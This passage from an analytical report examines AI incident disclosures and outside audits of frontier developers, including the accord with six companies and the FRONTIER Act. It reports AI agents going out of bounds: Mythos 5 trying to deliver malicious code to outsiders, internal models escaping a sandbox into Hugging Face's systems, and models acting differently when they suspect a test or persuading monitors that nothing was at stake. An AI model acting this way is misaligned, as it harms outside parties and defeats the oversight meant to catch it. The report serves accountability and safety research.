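The two October reports differ slightly on blame, each favoring the side that wrote it. Järviniemi and colleagues consider only the model's alignment and refer readers elsewhere for the institute's security changes. Anthropic opens by explaining that the institute had enabled internet access and the usual safeguards were off. It also judged the model's overreach somewhat less serious than in Anthropic's own July case, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions made success within the rules very difficult, if not impossible.

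The faulty instructions are a weaker excuse than that suggests. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received them in ten runs and tried the route they prohibited in seven. The institute adds that agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic was stricter with its model on dishonesty and said it had never seen Mythos 5 or any other Claude model try to manipulate real people in this way.

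The clearest disagreement concerns the newer models that Anthropic now sells, so it matters commercially. In its replays, these models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. UK AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models wrote that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The institute would not attribute the improvement to better training, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use.

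Anthropic's September figures show that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time in its own simulation of the earlier intrusion, far more often than in the institute's scenarios. The set-ups differed, so the results don't contradict each other. Anthropic's stake is an obvious explanation for its more hopeful reading, but a company that only wanted to flatter its new models would not have published the 30% figure.

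The institute could also examine a competitor's models with their reasoning exposed, which Anthropic would have found difficult. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the scenarios, but in 89% of runs it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. In the replays of the incident, six of the seven models shown often attacked even though, when asked directly, they said this would harm real people. The fault therefore isn't unique to Anthropic, and Anthropic's word alone would have been poor evidence of that.

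The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because these teams worked closely together and discussed their findings before publishing. But they still disagreed about the newer models after those discussions, which suggests that neither could dictate the other's conclusions. UK AISI has said it is sharing the transcripts with METR so that someone who built neither the test nor the model can review them.

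### Incidents that nobody can count

Most of these cases became public because an institution looked for them and chose to publish them, as Google did with its training error. A count of incidents is therefore a bad measure of safety. Anthropic has four intrusions on its record partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. A developer that had never searched would have none to report and might look safer. UK AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

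Anthropic's second scan was very large, but it may still have missed intrusions. It found all four known intrusions, but four cases are a small test. A scan that caught only 47% of such intrusions would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Another reason for doubt is that Claude did the second stage of the reading. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because they accepted the model's arguments that nothing real was at stake.

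Incidents with outside victims are more likely to become known. The GitHub maintainer could have told the story without the institute, and the Philadelphia police could have traced the false tip. When an agent misbehaves only inside a company, the company usually holds the only record. Published cases therefore probably include too few internal incidents, which may be the most informative about whether a developer can control its models.

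The Record reported in August that the series of disclosures had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. A duty to report would help more with incidents that companies know about than with those they never detect. A company that faced penalties for each report might also search for incidents less thoroughly.

The Shanghai laboratory's risk reports and its paper on SafeWork-R1 describe no incident like these involving a model it built, though it may have published an account of one elsewhere. CAISSI tests American models too, but its publications have stopped, so the public might never learn of an incident in one of those tests.

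## Trials of outside checks on developers

Outsiders would have more reason to believe a developer's reports from its own tests and logs if someone else could check them. Companies have tried several kinds of outside checks since 2025, and six large American firms have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

Outside checks serve different purposes. A reviewer reads the developer's evidence and judges whether it supports the developer's conclusion. A tester runs her own tests using other methods, which may reveal an ability that the developer's prompts missed. A specialist adds knowledge the developer lacks, such as how hard a particular virus is to grow. Testers and specialists increase the share of faults that are found. A reviewer can increase the share of faults that the company reports, but only if she sees all the results, not just those the company selected.

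### Rivals and reviewers

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each published its results that August. Each gave the other API access with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, scheming and made-up facts.

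Anthropic and OpenAI each reported strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions over a user's but declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. Anthropic's praise for o3 is probably the most believable of these results, because it didn't benefit Anthropic commercially.

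Laffont warned that two parties who check each other can trade favours. Competitors are also tempted to judge each other too harshly, since each gains when the other looks bad. A single exchange of tests can't show which temptation would be stronger if such tests became routine. The exchange also couldn't have affected a release, because all the models tested were already on sale and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out.

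METR has reviewed companies' reasoning as well as testing their models. In October 2025, when Claude Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low, but not negligible. METR published a review that endorsed the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. Readers learned more from this than they would have from a bare endorsement, because they could see which steps a competent critic found weak.

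OpenAI sought a similar review before its August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download. It had trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a criminal might achieve, and it asked outside experts, including METR, to criticise the method. OpenAI said it acted on about half of their recommendations, which led to some new analyses. It still concluded that the model fell short of its High threshold, and released gpt-oss.

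### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper check, in which evaluators work in the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee who does similar risk work. They can watch how the company's AI agents behave on its real systems, which nobody can do through a public interface.

METR ran the first trial, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

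The second trial followed an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. They could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Nor could they query the model involved, whereas UK AISI could replay its own incident with the model that caused it. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

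Charnock and colleagues accept that both trials were narrow. They want evaluators to stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction mattered to the conclusions. A developer that refused a request for access would have to give the evaluators its reasons. Serious concerns that the developer left unresolved would go to its board or a similar body, and eventually to a government.

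Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to ongoing use of embedded evaluators. Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support. In February, Anthropic dropped an earlier unilateral commitment to pause, so a signed and published contract with an evaluator would be better evidence than a chief executive's statement.

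Permanent evaluators might also grow too comfortable with the companies they evaluate, as the offshore inspectors in Lake Charles did. An evaluator who has lunch with the same safety team for two years could come to share its view of which problems are serious. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but they would need time to learn each company's systems, and companies would worry about what they had seen at competitors.

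None of these checks is known to have stopped or delayed a release, but some revealed new information. Anthropic's staff found the company's fourth intrusion while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had read them, so the prospect of outside review was enough to uncover a missing case.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from reading a company's summary to searching its servers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so readers can tell how much an audit proves.

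| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | That the information is accurate and complete | Best current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | The company's risks more broadly, with more non-public information | Less of what the company says, but still that it is not hiding something important | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
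| 3 | A fuller range of systems and internal processes | Less again, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out deception that would matter to the verdict | Almost nothing important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company has 1,000 internal test results and has left 50 bad ones out of its system card. An auditor who picks 50 results at random from the full list and compares them with the card has a better than 90% chance of catching at least one omission. But if the company deletes the 50 bad results from the list before handing it over, she will find no omissions, however many results she checks. She has to trust the list at the first level, whereas at the fourth she would have to establish that no other list exists.

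Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. The fourth is difficult because a company could train a model that appears in none of its records, so an auditor might need to account for most of the company's computing hardware as well as its documents. The auditor would also have to avoid taking away secrets valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI systems summarize or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly, and they want the leading companies to run early pilots of the third level and later of the fourth.

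An audit's level measures confidence in its findings, not the safety of the model. A fourth-level audit could establish beyond doubt that a company's safeguards were poor, so a company that advertised the level of its audit without the findings would mislead customers.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies would begin with internal risk reviews and then bring in outside auditors, whose reports the boards would review independently (IANS,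 *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*, 2026). If that happens, directors will have a source of information about the models besides their own management.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when administration officials met the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By the same day, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

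Companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start without agreed standards to audit against. The board committees may also meet before there are any audit results. METR needed three weeks to test part of one company's monitoring. A new auditor will have a month, and some of that will go to getting passwords and signing confidentiality agreements.

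Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The announced commitments also don't set criteria for who qualifies as an auditor or require companies to publish the results. A company could hire a consulting firm that has never tested a model, keep the report private, and still meet every deadline. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after the summer's break-ins, but the controls wouldn't reveal whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

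The accord could still be useful. Six companies will have outside auditors, which they were not required to have before, and customers or insurers can start asking to see the reports. Its value depends on choices the companies have not yet announced.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would settle most of what the accord leaves open. It would create two kinds of outside judge. An auditor would certify that a company follows its own safety framework, and an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, would decide whether the framework is good enough. This account of their roles comes from Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

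| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act, yearly auditor | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | The same |
| Companies covered | Six signatories | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
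| Who qualifies | No announced rule | Firms with proven competence and no financial interest in the developer | Firms with a Commerce Department licence |
| Access | No announced rule | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | The same |
| Publication | No announced duty | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The same |
| Timing | No date for finishing | Every year | At least every six months |

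Many frameworks are vague, and an auditor who checks only compliance has to pass a company that keeps its promises, however weak they are. The verifier could find the promises themselves inadequate. It would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials had seen it. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model but would have to state the grounds, unlike in June, when the department never explained its controls on Anthropic's models.

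The verifier asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that leaves a lot of room for judgment. Anyone who expects AI to cure major diseases can use it to justify a large risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The definition of covered models could also become outdated. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government could raise that threshold by regulation, but the bill doesn't provide for lowering it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law. The sponsors wanted a narrow law. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups.

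A new official, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would license the verifiers. Commerce also promotes American AI and houses CAISI, so the conflict of interest in CAISI's mandate would reappear in the choice of verifiers. The bill does better on publication because companies would have to publish the reports themselves. Officials couldn't keep a verdict secret merely by telling an agency to stop publishing, although they would rule on disputes about redactions.

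The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit rules. Illinois already has a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to have a yearly third-party audit, and the sponsors' summary lists it among the state laws they had in mind. If Commerce were slow to license verifiers, the country could temporarily have fewer working checks than under state law alone.

The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, and that the House referred it to two committees that day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor. By early December, no vote on the FRONTIER Act had been reported. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress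 ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

### Who pays the auditor

Under both the accord and the bill, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Gujarat's auditors missed or hid most violations under the same arrangement. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but auditors know that the developer can still replace them with a more lenient auditor the next year.

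The bill contains two checks on verifiers. A verifier would lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. Commerce could also order a fresh assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but this would happen only when an official chose to order one, unlike the random surprise readings in Gujarat.

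The threat of losing its licence may not be enough by itself to keep a verifier honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence is worth $200 million to a verifier, and one large client accounts for $50 million of that. The client will leave if the verifier reports a serious weakness. If there is a 5% chance that the weakness will come to light some other way, staying silent costs the verifier $10 million on average, while reporting it costs $50 million. Reporting is less expensive only if the chance of exposure exceeds 25%, and catastrophic weaknesses may stay hidden for years. Regular random rechecks would raise the chance of exposure.

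Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Verifiers would be accountable to the licensing office but hardly at all to victims, although Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for creating a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The argument for immunity is that few firms would take the job if a single mistake could bankrupt them.

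Auditors may also own shares, either in the company they audit or in a competitor that would gain from a delay. The bill bars a firm from doing the yearly audit if the firm or the developer has a financial interest in the other. Many qualified individuals used to work for AI companies and may still hold shares from those jobs, but the bill only requires the audit report to disclose their conflicts of interest. Advisers in Cain's coin-jar experiment became more biased after disclosure, so it would be safer to require staff to sell their shares or stay off the audit. Commerce could write such a rule for verifiers, because the bill requires it to set conflict-of-interest requirements for their staff and leaders.

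Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that would make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, and call for urgent work on alternatives to developers paying their own auditors. A levy on large developers could pay for a central fund like Gujarat's, although random assignment would be harder with so few AI auditors.

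METR avoids part of the problem by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on the companies to grant it access. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several METR employees among its many co-authors, along with people from other organisations that evaluate models. These co-authors know the work well, and their organisations would gain if audits became compulsory.

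### Shallow audits, scarce auditors and suspicious models

Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Their main safeguard against this is to let auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has selected. They also say that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so each finding should state its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold. By that standard, yearly audits are too infrequent, and even audits every six months would miss some models entirely. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring a verifier to issue a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding is no longer valid.

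Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the bill starts oversight too late because it lacks contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with statements its bank produced at the time, whereas an AI auditor has mostly the company's own logs. Requiring developers to keep full records of training and testing would cost little compared with training a model and would make every later audit more informative.

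The shortage of experts is harder to fix. All six signatories of the accord are looking for auditors in the same month, and testers already complain that they get days instead of the weeks they once had. Brundage and colleagues suggest joint teams and subcontracting, and the FRONTIER Act allows a verifier to hand specialized work to others while staying responsible for it. These arrangements make better use of existing experts but don't produce new ones. If demand exceeds supply, companies will hire people who can only follow a checklist, and the audits will be shallow whatever the rules are.

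Companies also object to letting outsiders see so much. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules in a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. Charnock and colleagues concede that an on-site evaluator will come across secrets unrelated to her task, but argue that sensitive material is safer if she reads it under supervision in the company's building than if the company sends it to her. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require supervised on-site reading and even restrict a yearly auditor's note-taking. A company that used that power freely could make it hard for the auditor to support an unwelcome finding.

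A model's ability to recognise tests undermines outside audits as much as the developer's own evaluations. If an auditor's simulation were no more convincing to GPT-6 Astra than UK AISI's, the auditor would learn just as little about how the model behaves outside tests. Repeating the developer's tests, or inventing more of the same kind, doesn't solve this.

Deeper access can partly address the problem of models suspecting a test in two ways. First, an evaluator inside the company can read logs of what its agents did during ordinary work, when they had less reason to suspect a test. The logs are imperfect evidence because a model may leave things out of its written reasoning, but they do record its real actions. Second, the evaluator can work with the model's internal calculations. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent awareness of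 being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. An outside auditor could repeat that experiment only with access to the model's internals, which few companies have offered anyone.
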